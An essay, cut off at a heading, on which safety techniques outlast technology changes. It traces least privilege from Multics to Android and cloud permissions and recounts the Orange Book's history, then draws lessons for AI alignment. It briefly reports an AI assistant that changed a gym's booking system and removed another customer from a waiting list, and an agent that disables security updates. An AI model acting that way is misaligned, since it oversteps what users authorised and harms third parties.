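# Which safety techniques survive a change of technology: the record of computer security and engineering, and what it suggests for AI alignment

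## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Some safety techniques stay useful after the technology they were designed for has gone. In 1975 the MIT researchers Saltzer and Schroeder advised in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and user should hold only the permissions needed for the job, a rule they called least privilege. In May 2026 six government agencies from five countries applied the same rule to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose actions and carry them out. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), calls "strict adherence to the principle of least privilege" critical. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency among the six, advised against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

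Little of the technology around the 1975 rule is still in use. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote when many people shared one computer through typewriter terminals, and a padlock was a reasonable way to keep strangers off a terminal. They took their examples from systems such as MIT's CTSS, Honeywell's Multics and TENEX, all of which left service long ago. UNIX, also on their list, is a notable exception, since its descendants are still in use.

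So a sentence of advice outlasted most of the devices built to carry it out. Whether that is typical, and why it happens, matters to people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, because they are also building protections for a technology that may not last. They have to worry about a generation change, which is a shift in the underlying technology large enough that earlier designs no longer describe the systems in use.

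### Four kinds of safety knowledge

"Safety technique" covers several different things, and they age differently. A bank vault is enough to tell them apart.

A mechanism is a particular device that provides protection in a particular setting, such as the door, bolts or combination lock of a bank's steel vault. In computing, a mechanism may also be an algorithm or a piece of code that works on one kind of machine.

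The bank also has a rule that nobody opens the vault alone, so the manager knows half of the combination and the head cashier knows the other half. This rule is a principle, which means a general rule of design that doesn't specify a particular machine. It would apply equally well to an electronic keypad. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a two-key rule for computers and noted that it was already used for safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons.

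A bank can test a vault by hiring a safecracker, handing over the drawings and timing the break-in. This is a method, meaning a repeatable way to find out whether something is safe. Handing over the drawings makes the test much harder to pass, because the safecracker can plan the break-in around the lock's weak points. Security researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack.

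After the test, the manufacturer promises that nobody with hand tools can get through the door in under thirty minutes. This promise is a guarantee, which is a claim that some bad event cannot happen, given stated assumptions. Here the assumptions are that the attacker has only hand tools, has less than thirty minutes and goes through the door, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone who breaks through the wall next to it.

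Now thieves get hold of cutting torches. The guarantee is still true but of little use, since no serious thief brings hand tools any more. The bank replaces the door and hires a safecracker to repeat the test with a torch. The two-person rule needs no change because it never depended on the steel, but it also did nothing to stop the torch. A principle can outlive a technology partly because it guarantees less. Saltzer and Schroeder said their own principles "serve best as warnings", meaning that a design that breaks one deserves a closer look but may still be fine.

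### Three meanings of "survived"

A technique can survive in three senses. People may still cite it in textbooks, standards and arguments about design, or working systems may still use it. It may also still be effective, which means that it prevents the harm it is supposed to prevent under today's threats.

Security techniques are often praised but ignored in practice, or widely used but not very effective. Smith (2012) looked back at the 1975 principles and found that one of them, the idea that protections should fit the way users think, was "honored more in breach than observance". People kept praising it while shipping products that ignored it. Practically every system of the time used passwords, but they worked less well than their designers hoped. Smith points out that decades of nagging had not persuaded many users to pick passwords that are hard to guess or to stop reusing them, as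 surveys and breaches kept showing.

Citation is the easiest of the three to establish, because standards and textbooks are public. Evidence of use is patchier, since companies seldom publish how their systems work inside. Effectiveness is the hardest to establish, because someone has to show that an attack or accident would have done more damage without the technique. Later sections report all three where evidence exists, and treat citation alone as a weak kind of survival.

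### Terms from computer security

A threat model states who or what may cause harm and what they can do. For a bridge, it might list wind and heavy lorries. For a password, it describes a person guessing, and Saltzer and Schroeder show how much the password's strength depends on who is guessing. A four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values. Someone typing one guess every five seconds at a terminal, without sleep, would need about 26 days to try them all. If the threat model instead includes a spy with a large computer that tries a million passwords a second, the same password lasts less than half a second.

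Friction is protection that only makes an attack tedious, as even a long password does, whereas a hard barrier rules out a step of the attack. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a hard barrier in the computers of their day, a piece of hardware that compared every memory address a program requested with the range assigned to that program and refused any address outside it. An attacker can't get past a correct comparison by guessing. They would have to find a mistake in how engineers had built the check or wait for the hardware to fail, and nobody could reliably estimate how long that would take.

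The same memory check lets one computer imitate several, called virtual machines, each with its own private memory. A programmer working inside a virtual machine can treat it as a complete but slightly slow computer. This simplified view is an example of an abstraction layer, a description of a lower part of a system that omits some details and that designers of higher parts rely on. Nobody could build large systems without such descriptions. But the virtual machines share one physical processor, and a description of one that leaves out its neighbours can also leave out something that matters for security.

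The trusted computing base consists of the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards agency, includes hardware, software and firmware (the software built into devices). "Trusted" means that the system depends on these parts, whether or not they deserve trust. In the virtual machine example, the base includes the checking hardware and the supervisor, the program that assigns each user a range of memory. If the supervisor assigns the wrong range, one user's programs can read another's data even if everything else works correctly. A smaller base leaves fewer places for such a mistake.

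A reference monitor is a component that checks every request for access, cannot be bypassed or altered, and is small enough to verify. The requirement to check every access to every object is called complete mediation. NIST's entry *general reference monitor concept* cites report ESD-TR-73-51, which UC Davis' *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I* identifies as a planning study that James P. Anderson wrote in October 1972. The idea has lasted since then, though perhaps mostly as a citation. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of an entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls, still lists the reference monitor with almost the same three conditions. It also shows that none of the catalogue's low, moderate and high baselines, the starting sets of controls for systems at each level of risk, includes it. An organisation could therefore follow the strictest baseline in full without building a reference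 monitor. Some surely build one anyway, but the catalogue doesn't record how many.

Defence in depth is the use of several layers of protection so that one failure does not cause harm. Smith specifies that the layers should be independent. To see why, suppose each of three layers misses one attack in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three always miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through, and two of the layers add nothing. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several supposedly independent protections at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares alignment techniques by the ways in which each could fail and finds that many of them plausibly share the same weaknesses. All but one, for instance, are open to the problem that good behaviour learned in training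 may not carry over to new situations. The paper argues that if such failures are strongly correlated, the risk of catastrophe is much higher than it may seem.

### Why alignment researchers ask

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, answer questions and produce code. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an AI agent as usually consisting of a language model connected to external tools, data sources, memory and some way of planning, so that the system can pursue a goal without a person approving each step.

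Alignment is easiest to understand from a case where it went slightly wrong. In August 2026 ABC News reported on an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the assistant made changes in the booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user got the bookings but had never approved these methods. The agencies' guidance gives a more serious example, in which an agent told to keep a computer system running as much as possible switches off security updates because they require a restart.

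Least privilege would have limited the damage in both cases, and it needs no theory of how language models work. Much alignment research does depend on how the models work. For example, inspecting the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is no use if the model writes out none. But a test that sets tasks and records what the system does could run on almost any successor, although the results might not mean the same thing. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, describes training methods as constantly changing and acknowledges that its own proposals mostly fit the kinds of model that dominate today.

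Past changes give some idea of how long researchers have before the next one. The blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmarks that led to current systems. Modern deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, arrived around 2010. The transformer, the network design used in today's language models, followed in 2017. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of their answers came in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering came in 2024. Not all of these are generation changes in the sense above. The transformer probably is one, but training on ratings only changed what developers did with a network design they already had.

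The post then estimates the wait for another advance as big as the transformer using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a while will probably last about as long again. In its simplest form, a design that is *t* years old has a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) of lasting at least *s* more years. The transformer was nine years old at the time of writing, so its chance of holding its place was 9/18, or one half, for another nine years and 9/12, or three quarters, for another three. The chance of a successor within three years was therefore one in four. For an advance as big as deep learning itself, the chance was one in two within sixteen years and one in four within about five.

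A formula whose only input is the age of a design is weak evidence, so the exact figures are unreliable. The post treats them as an upper bound because the number of AI researchers is growing very fast and AI systems will increasingly contribute to the research. The change could take longer, though, because an industry with so much money in one design has reasons to stay with it. The post partly accepts this, predicting that the leading companies will not pursue new designs for as long as larger language models keep improving. Either way, the interval is short enough that alignment researchers have to ask which parts of today's work would still apply to a new design.

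### Limits of the evidence

The nine cases in the following sections all have good records, which makes them a biased sample. People write histories of ideas that became famous or failed spectacularly. A principle that a committee published and everyone forgot leaves few records, so the famous ones make principles in general look more durable than they are. For example, Smith briefly mentions that after a 1991 US National Research Council study recommended a standard set of security principles, both NIST and the International Organization for Standardization took up the task, but the field largely abandoned the resulting lists. Nobody knows how many other lists were abandoned, so nine cases cannot yield a survival rate for principles or for anything else, though they can show how particular techniques lasted or failed.

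Many security failures may also have gone unrecorded. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that normal use does not reveal a flaw that allows improper access, because normal users do not try to get in improperly. A clever attacker who finds the flaw can also erase the traces. A long period without known break-ins may therefore mean either that a protection works or that nobody has looked for failures.

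Even the origins of the successful ideas are uncertain. Saltzer and Schroeder caution, on a page reproduced in Levchenko's lecture slides *Principles* (2017), that many of the founding ideas spread by word of mouth or internal memo. They tried to credit the person who first saw that an idea applied to computers, who was not always the person who first thought of it. Some of these ideas may be much older than their first appearance in print.

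## Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, 1975 to 2026

### Multics

Much of the 1975 paper came out of work on Multics, a shared computer system that MIT developed with Honeywell and, until 1969, Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its designers expected people to buy computing much as they buy electricity, from a central plant with many customers. According to *GE-645 Multics System, Artist's Rendition*, MIT's fact sheet on the first installation, the machine had two processors, each running about 435,000 instructions a second, and could serve 35 people at once in spring 1970. A later installation at General Motors had over 17,000 registered users.

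Customers of such a plant may not trust each other, but some of them want to share files. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer 1974) described how the system protected users' files while letting them share some. Every file had an access control list of the people who could use it and whether each could read it, change it or run it as a program. Each entry consisted of a person, a project and a compartment (a label that the user picked when logging in), and an asterisk in any position matched any value. The entry `*.Inventory.*` therefore applied to everyone on the inventory project.

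These lists distinguished between people, but one person also runs many programs, some of which deserve more trust than others. Multics separated programs with eight protection rings, numbered 0 to 7, which Schroeder and Saltzer described in *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (1972). A program in any ring could do everything that programs in higher-numbered rings could do, so programs in ring 0 had the most privileges. A program could always move to a higher-numbered ring, since that only gave up privileges. The processor let it move to a lower-numbered ring only by entering at a fixed point called a gate. If Alice wants Bob to read a sensitive file only through a program of hers that records each time he reads it, she can reserve the file for a lower-numbered ring and give her program a gate. Bob's own programs run in a higher-numbered ring, so they can call hers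 but can't open the file themselves.

Saltzer wrote that the Multics team worked out its design principles during the project rather than in advance. Saltzer (1973), a draft titled *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, lists nine principles. An undated version has seven, and the published article has five. The 1975 paper has eight, presented only as examples, so the famous list is one selection from a larger body of advice.

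The rings depended on special hardware. According to *Multics timeline 1965-2014*, Honeywell decided in the mid-1980s not to build another generation of it. MIT switched its Multics off in January 1988, and the last site, a Canadian defence installation in Halifax, followed in October 2000. Access control lists survived because designers of other systems copied them, and Windows still has them.

### The eight principles and two doubtful ones

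The table gives the eight principles in plain words. The examples come from Saltzer and Schroeder, Saltzer's account of Multics, and Smith's 2012 review.

| Principle | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the design small enough to inspect line by line | The hardware that keeps users' programs apart also protects the supervisor program from them |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule grants it | A shop keeps its back door locked, with a panic lock for emergencies |
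| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object | When an owner edited a Multics access list, the system at once corrected every stored permission derived from it |
| Open design | Do not rely on attackers' ignorance of the design | The US National Security Agency encrypts classified data with a published cipher |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where feasible | Two padlocks secured the launch codes of a Titan II missile, so neither crew member could launch alone |
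| Least privilege | Grant only the permissions the job needs | Armies share secrets on a "need-to-know" basis |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little machinery between users as possible | A programmer puts a new function in a library that each user can replace, instead of in the supervisor |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy to use and close to how users think | The Multics team dropped a flexible kind of default access list because it led to frequent mistakes |

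The argument for fail-safe defaults shows the reasoning behind the list. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually shuts out someone who should get in, and that person complains. If the rule instead forbids access, a mistake lets in someone who should stay out, and nobody may ever notice. Multics deliberately broke this principle. An owner could open a file to a whole project and add an entry that shut out one member, because the alternative was to list everyone else by name. Saltzer recorded the violation and the reason for it, which is roughly how he and Schroeder meant designers to use the principles.

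Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed two ideas from physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. The first, work factor, means comparing the effort needed to break a protection with the attacker's resources. The comparison works for password guessing but not for an attacker who searches for programming mistakes. The second, compromise recording, means settling for reliable evidence of a break-in where prevention is too hard. An unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet works this way, because a thief can get at the papers only by wrecking the cabinet. A computer intruder usually leaves no physical damage and may also be able to erase the record.

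Both ideas are now standard practice. Smith reported that every secure system keeps logs of events for later inspection, and that work factor is the reason for long encryption keys, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses. He thought the field had gained enough experience with other kinds of flaw to apply work factor more widely. In *Security Design Principles*, a longer version of the same article with a later afterword, Smith links the use of logging to a change in expectations. Engineers in the 1970s assumed that a computer built to be secure would stay secure if people operated it correctly. Today's systems change constantly, so their operators keep checking them. The original objection to logs was sound, and an intruder with enough control can still delete them, but an imperfect record turned out to be much more useful than none.

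### Smith's audit and the later lists

Smith came to the 1975 list while writing an introductory textbook. He reviewed 12 security textbooks from the previous ten years and found that most avoid listing principles, even some with "principles" in the title. Almost all 12 recognise least privilege. He judged the other principles mostly from his own knowledge of the field, not from a count.

He judged that five of the eight still thrive: least privilege, open design, fail-safe defaults, separation of privilege and least common mechanism. Least common mechanism survived more or less by accident. In the 1970s, people who distrusted each other shared a computer because they couldn't afford one each. When prices fell, they bought their own and so shared less, without having to apply the principle.

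The other three had lapsed, each for a different reason. Economy of mechanism lapsed because companies sell new versions by adding features, and every feature adds complexity. Smith notes that a Unix system of the 1970s could support a dozen people with a megabyte of memory, while one person at a modern desktop easily uses a gigabyte. Complete mediation became harder on networks, where an email may pass a firewall, a virus scanner and a spam filter, none of which has enough information to make the whole decision. Psychological acceptability remained a popular goal, but cost usually came first. For instance, the graphical screens for setting file permissions still required users to understand the low-level settings.

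Two of these verdicts are already dated. Corporate networks have returned to checking every request, under the name "zero trust", and cloud computing again runs strangers' programs on shared processors, which turned out to leak information. A principle that practitioners have dropped may become useful again if conditions change, and the apparent success of another may depend on the price of hardware.

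The later lists that Smith describes mostly did worse than the original. In 1992 the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, published nine very general principles, including ethics, timeliness and democracy. NIST's 1996 list included the advice that security should be cost-effective. An international group revised its "Generally Accepted System Security Principles" several times, but the group apparently ran out of money in 1999, and an attempt to revive the principles in 2003 also failed. These lists were more abstract than the 1975 one, so abstraction alone does not make advice last.

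In 2001 NIST published a longer list, of 33 technical principles. One was to isolate systems open to the public from "mission critical resources". This assumed that a business's critical systems were separate from its public ones, which stopped being true for companies that depend on online sales. They can't follow the principle because their public website is their most critical resource.

The same NIST list includes layered security, which most people call defence in depth. This idea is missing from the 1975 paper's eight principles and from its two doubtful ones. By 2008 a computing curriculum from two professional societies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, gave it as its only example of a security design principle, and Smith included it in his own textbook's list of eight. It may be absent from the 1975 paper because designers then still hoped to build a core without mistakes,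 which would make extra layers less important. The Multics team was trying to shrink the most protected part of its system until someone could check all of it.

Saltzer and Frans Kaashoek revisited the principles in a 2009 textbook, *Principles of Computer System Design*. By Smith's account, it keeps six of the original eight and restates psychological acceptability as "least astonishment", the rule that a system should not surprise its users. Smith does not list separation of privilege among the principles that carried over. The book also calls for "sweeping simplifications", advises designing for repeated revision, and adds a principle of minimising secrets. Smith illustrates the last with a fighter jet project of the late 1990s that needed dozens of separately managed encryption keys, which became extremely difficult to run.

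The 2009 book and the 2012 audit differ on four of the principles. Saltzer and Kaashoek kept economy of mechanism and complete mediation, which Smith thought practitioners had abandoned, and left out work factor and compromise recording, which practitioners had adopted. The book's list was advice on how to build systems, while Smith asked what people actually did. Judging the survival of the 1975 principles by the textbook alone would therefore give a rather different answer from Smith's.

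Five out of eight is still a high score. Smith compares Saltzer and Schroeder's list with the principles for hand-operated ciphers that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. Most experts now recognise only one of Kerckhoffs's principles, the rule against secret designs.

### Least privilege from Multics to the cloud

The evidence of survival is strongest for least privilege, because it appears in nearly every list and textbook above. The mechanisms used to implement it changed with each new platform.

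Multics controlled access with access control lists and rings. Unix, which Bell Laboratories developed after leaving the Multics project, replaced them with a simpler scheme. Each file had an owner and a few permission bits that set whether the owner, the owner's group and everybody else could read, change or run it. One administrator account, called root, could bypass these permissions. Anyone who maintained the machine therefore had to have either ordinary permissions or all of them.

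The sudo command partly addressed this by letting an approved user run a single command with the administrator's rights and then return to ordinary ones. Windows later added a similar feature, User Account Control. Both limit how long a person holds dangerous permissions, but they do little to restrict ordinary programs. On a traditional Unix or Windows machine, a program can do whatever the person who started it can do, so a game can read its player's tax returns.

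Phones made that arrangement hard to defend, because people install dozens of apps from companies they know nothing about. Android, Google's phone system, gave each app its own Unix account, a mechanism originally meant to keep people apart. An app has to declare a permission to use anything outside its own area, such as the camera or the address book. At first, users had to accept an app's whole list of permissions at installation or do without the app. *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (Liao and Xing, 2026) explains that Android 6.0 instead began asking users for sensitive permissions while the app is running.

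Android retains some of the older design. It sorts permissions into groups, and once a user has approved one permission in a group, an update can add others from the same group without asking the user again. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) confirmed that this still happens in Android 16. Of 2.24 million apps for which an archive held more than one version, 17% had gained permissions this way. The odds of such a gain were about a third higher among apps that virus scanners flagged as malware. This modest difference suggests that most of these gains come from carelessness.

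Companies that rent computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft write access rules instead. A typical rule specifies who or what is requesting access, which actions and resources the rule covers, and whether to allow or deny the request (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026, *Permissions on the Loose*). The requester may be a single function, a small piece of code that runs when, for example, somebody uploads a photo. A Multics programmer would recognize much of this, including the asterisk, which stood for any user, project or compartment in Multics and can stand for any action or resource in Amazon's rules.

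At each step the thing that receives permissions became smaller, from a person to an app to one function of an app. This follows the principle of least privilege, but it also requires more decisions about what to permit. The owner of a Multics file chose among permissions to read, write and run it. Amazon's file storage service alone has more than a hundred actions, and a developer who wants to follow the principle has to pick the few that each function needs.

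### How much permission programs actually hold

Multics gave rise to the principle but did not fully follow it either. In an early measurement, Saltzer found that about 300 of its roughly 2,000 program modules were in the most protected area, where a mistake in any of them could undo the protection of the whole system. At about 200 lines each, that made 60,000 lines to check, which he thought redesign could cut perhaps tenfold. He also admitted to an "overprivileged system administrator". For instance, the program that prepared bills for storage had to be able to read every directory in the system, because the usage figures were kept there.

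Liao and Xing analysed 9,875 Android apps with at least ten million downloads each. Their tool compared the permissions that each app declares with those that its code appears to use, and flagged 19.77% of the apps for declaring at least one they don't need. When the researchers checked 30 of the flagged apps by hand, they confirmed 23, which would bring the share down to about 15%. They didn't estimate how many cases the tool missed. Among the flagged apps, 248 still declare a permission that Android retired in version 5.0, with no sign that their code uses it.

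Other counts are much higher. The American shopping apps in *Security and Privacy Assessment of U.S. and Non-U.S. Android E-Commerce Applications* (2025) declared about 20 permissions on average and used about 7, whereas Liao and Xing found fewer than two unneeded permissions per flagged app. Shopping apps may request more unneeded permissions than most apps, but differences between the tools probably account for part of the gap. To decide that a permission is unnecessary, a tool needs a map from each Android command to the permission it requires. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) stresses the importance of a precise map, and Liao and Xing say that no complete one exists. Unneeded permissions are clearly common on phones, but their exact number is uncertain.

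The cloud figures are worse. Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied 789 open-source applications, containing 1,293 functions, that run on Amazon's Lambda service. They worked out from the code which permissions each application needed and compared them with those its developers had granted. They found that 47.7% of the applications had more permissions than they needed. The median application had nine permissions and needed one.

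In one of their examples, a task-management program has five functions, which list, add, change and delete tasks in a shared table. The developer wrote one rule giving every function the same six permissions, for a total of 30. Each function needs only one, so 25 are unnecessary. An attacker who takes over the function that lists tasks can therefore delete them all. In the full sample, 88.6% of applications relied on a single set of permissions like this. Where developers wrote separate rules for each function, the average share of unnecessary permissions fell from about 74% to about 41%, so separate rules helped considerably but didn't solve the problem.

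Twelve applications held permissions of the kind that let a program switch off audit logs or delete alarms, and none needed them. An intruder could use these permissions to erase evidence of the intrusion, a concern Saltzer and Schroeder raised in 1975 when they discussed compromise recording.

These numbers probably overstate the surplus somewhat. When the researchers cut five applications down to the permissions their tool identified as necessary and ran them on Amazon's real service, only 21 of 31 functions still worked as before, compared with 29 in a simulated version of the service. Some of the permissions the tool classed as unnecessary may therefore have been needed. The sample also consists of public projects, and large companies with security teams may do better, though they don't always. Yeboah-Duako and Datta trace the Capital One breach to a rule with an asterisk in place of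 a resource name, which exposed more than 700 storage areas and the customer data in them. A narrower rule would not have kept the attacker out, but it would have left much less to steal, which is decent evidence that least privilege works when people apply it.

The reasons programs get more privilege than they need have changed little in fifty years. Saltzer gave three reasons for the 300 modules: putting functions in the protected area took fewer resources at the time, the team was in a hurry, and nobody had analysed some of the programs well enough to separate the parts that needed protection. Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe developers who use asterisks in permissions to get a program running sooner, because the documentation doesn't make clear which permissions it needs. The program breaks immediately if a permission is too narrow, but excess permissions cause no trouble until an attack.

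Liao and Xing partly blame the difficulty of turning a general principle into code. They studied data minimisation, the privacy rule that a program should handle no more personal data than it needs, which is similar to least privilege. They gave 30 Android programming tasks to three AI models and an AI coding tool, and each produced between 46 and 59 risky pieces of code. When they added 31 specific guidelines, such as removing a permission from the app's declaration when removing the feature that used it, the number fell to zero. The researchers wrote both the guidelines and the test, so the result makes the guidelines look somewhat more effective than they are. But the general principle presumably appeared many times in training data, and the models still wrote risky code without the specific guidelines.

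## The Orange Book and the end of its evaluation classes

In August 1983 the US Department of Defense issued the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which turned ideas like those in the 1975 principles into tests that a product could pass or fail. The document, reissued in 1985 and known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover, sorted computer systems into classes by how far a buyer could trust them with secrets. Evaluators rated products against it from 1984 to 1998.

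### What the classes were for

Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* traces the criteria to a problem the Air Force faced by 1970. Its Military Airlift Command wanted to plan ordinary cargo flights and occasional secret missions on the same computers, and some of the people using them had no security clearance. A Defense Department task force warned that no system of the time could do this safely. The 1972 panel that defined the reference monitor estimated that the lack of secure systems cost $100 million a year.

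At first the government paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, a Defense Department official, changed the plan so that manufacturers would build secure products for everyone and a government centre would grade them. The centre opened inside the National Security Agency in 1981.

The grades gave manufacturers a target, let buyers compare products, and let purchasing officers specify a grade in a contract. Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book, recalls in his memoir *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that this last use determined the book's structure. Purchasing officers could not judge rival computer designs, so he and his co-authors settled on a few strictly ordered classes, each including everything in the class below.

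The table condenses the summary in the National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991) and adds one detail from the criteria. The counts are Lipner's and include repeat ratings of new versions, as well as a few databases and network components.

| Class | What it required beyond the class below | Ratings, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing: this class was for products that failed evaluation | – |
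| C1 | Passwords, and controls that let users decide who may use their files | 1 |
| C2 | A log that traces actions to individual users, and no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on data, and access rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | The same rules for every part of the system, a formal model of them, and a search for hidden ways to pass information | 6 |
| B3 | A reference monitor, with all code not essential to security moved out of it | 5 |
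| A1 | No new features, but a mathematical analysis showing that the design fits the model | 4 |

Even in class A1, the proof covered only the design. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports a sharp dispute about this. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built software for proving theorems, objected that a verified design gives no reason to trust a program until someone shows that the program follows the design. Peter Neumann, who had led work on a provably secure operating system, replied that by the time anyone had proved a whole system correct, its maker would be selling a version three or four releases newer. Checking the design at least caught the worst mistakes early.

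A draft of the Orange Book included a higher class, A2, that required proof of the code itself, but the final version omitted it because nobody could yet meet it. On one early project, trained specialists verified between two and six lines of code per working day. At that rate, one person would need about 35 to 110 years to verify a 50,000-line program. Machine-checked proofs of whole systems came much later.

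### No reading up, no writing down

From class B1 upward, a system had to enforce rules that David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed in the early 1970s at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that advised the Air Force. With an ordinary Multics access list, the owner of a file decided who could read it. The Bell-LaPadula rules are mandatory, so they bind the owner too.

Suppose a computer has two levels, Unclassified and Secret. Alice has a Secret clearance and Bob has none. Alice keeps a convoy schedule in a Secret file. The first rule, no reading up, lets a program read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's. A program takes its level from the session of the person who runs it, so Alice's programs can read the schedule and Bob's can't.

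Bob can get around this rule. He writes a program for formatting documents and gives it to Alice. It formats her schedule correctly but also copies it into an Unclassified file. The program can read the schedule because it runs in Alice's session, and Bob can then read the copy without reading up. A program that performs a useful function while secretly doing something harmful is called a Trojan horse.

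The second rule, no writing down, lets a program write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's. Bob's program runs at Secret when Alice uses it, so it can't write to an Unclassified file, and nobody has to inspect the program to find out what Bob intended.

Together, the rules guarantee that information can only stay at its level or move up. If a program *p* reads file *a* and writes to file *b*, then *L*(*a*) ≤ *L*(*p*) ≤ *L*(*b*), where *L* is the level of a file or program. The guarantee also holds for any chain of programs that pass data through files. Full clearances also include categories, such as nuclear weapons, and a reader needs clearance for every category on the file's label.

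The guarantee made ordinary work awkward. Alice can't invite Bob to lunch from a Secret session, because the message would be a write down, so she has to start another session at the lower level. A program that manages a shared printer has to read Secret documents and also write to the queue for Unclassified ones, which breaks the second rule. Designers exempted such programs and called them trusted, but someone then had to verify each one separately. Lipner describes a Naval Research Laboratory experiment in which email under these rules was almost unusable. He writes that systems without exceptions did not work in practice, and that the exceptions undermined the mathematics.

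The guarantee also assumes that information travels only through files. MacKenzie and Pottinger give a counterexample that uses a common safety feature, which stops one program from changing a file while another is reading it. Bob's Trojan horse, running at Secret, opens an Unclassified file to signal a 1 and leaves it closed to signal a 0. Bob's own program repeatedly tries to write to the file, which fails for a 1 and succeeds for a 0. Engineers call this a covert channel, and neither program breaks a rule by using it. They could slow such channels down, but removing them all would have made the computer too slow for other users.

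A third difficulty concerned Bell and LaPadula's proof that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and checks that every change keeps to the rules. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described a "System Z" that responds to any request by lowering every label to the lowest level. Everyone can then read everything without breaking the rule against reading up. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that specialists disagree about whether this refutes the model. At the very least, the proof is of little use without a further rule about who may change the labels.

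### Why evaluation fell behind

The people who wrote the Orange Book had worked together for years and thought its wording was clear. Schaefer found that they often disagreed when evaluators asked them what particular terms meant. So the centre began issuing formal interpretations, which it treated like case law. Each took weeks, months or years, and most added requirements. A manufacturer waiting for an answer had to stop work or guess, and a wrong guess about the basic design was very expensive to correct.

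Evaluation results were hard to predict. IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to files on IBM mainframes, was an example of class C2 in a 1982 draft, but in 1984 it received only C1, in one of the first ratings. Two people who helped to shape the criteria give different reasons. Lipner remembers that the discussion centred on data left in reused storage, while Schaefer blames an option that let customers switch off the log to make the system faster.

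The centre's managers also refused to revise the Orange Book while they were trying to get the rest of the Defense Department to adopt it as an official standard, which took until December 1985. Schaefer recalls having to defend criteria he knew were flawed.

Computing was meanwhile moving away from the kind of system the Orange Book was written for, a single machine shared by many people. The National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991) found that evaluators had examined every rated computer without network software. Adding that software formally voided the rating. As late as 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a computer with no network connection and with its floppy drives disabled.

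The focus on secrecy also limited the market. Banks worried more about someone altering a record than about someone reading it, and they had no use for military clearances. The classes had no criteria for protection against tampering, so a manufacturer that added good protection got no credit for it.

Even the government bought few of the stronger systems. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had reached B2 or higher. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP and never recovered its costs. The classes existed largely to help purchasing officers, but when the Air Force tried to require a B2 system, a purchasing officer rejected the requirement as anticompetitive because only Multics could meet it.

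The centre then lowered its aim and promoted the slogan "C2 by '92". The number of C2 ratings rose, but Schaefer could not persuade the centre's director or most of its office chiefs to use any product on the approved list.

### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, then a leading computer manufacturer, tried to build an A1 system for its VAX computers. The project began in 1981, and a prototype was running by 1984. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that, to guard against a hostile employee planting hidden code, Digital kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, with no connection to the company's network.

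The system was built around a security kernel, a small core program meant to serve as the reference monitor. Digital's kernel grew to almost 50,000 executable statements, compared with about 1,000 instructions in a demonstration kernel that MITRE had written in the 1970s. The formal description of the Digital kernel's design would have run to over 12,000 lines, and the team never finished it. The developers were still confident that they could earn an A1 rating, and the trials with outside users that began in late 1989 went well.

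By then the VAX model that the kernel ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard office network, and potential customers complained. Many of them were also replacing shared computers with individual workstations. Export controls would probably have blocked many foreign sales, even to close NATO allies.

Digital cancelled the product in 1990. Lipner, the Orange Book's historian, was the manager responsible. He judged that the company could fix the technical problems but would never earn back the cost, though some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers.

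Other A1 projects suffered similar delays. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, entered development in 1984 and received its rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. If a manufacturer releases a new version every 18 months, a five-year evaluation leaves the rated version three releases behind. Most buyers chose new, unrated products over old, rated ones, so the cost of evaluation was spread over fewer sales, prices rose, and fewer manufacturers applied for ratings.

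The centre created a shortcut that let manufacturers update C2 and B1 products without a full new evaluation, but during Schaefer's time there, its staff could not agree on one for B2 and above. Delay therefore did the most damage to the classes that promised more security. It also weakened the standard, which depended on a steady supply of rated products that people wanted to buy.

### Replacement by the Common Criteria

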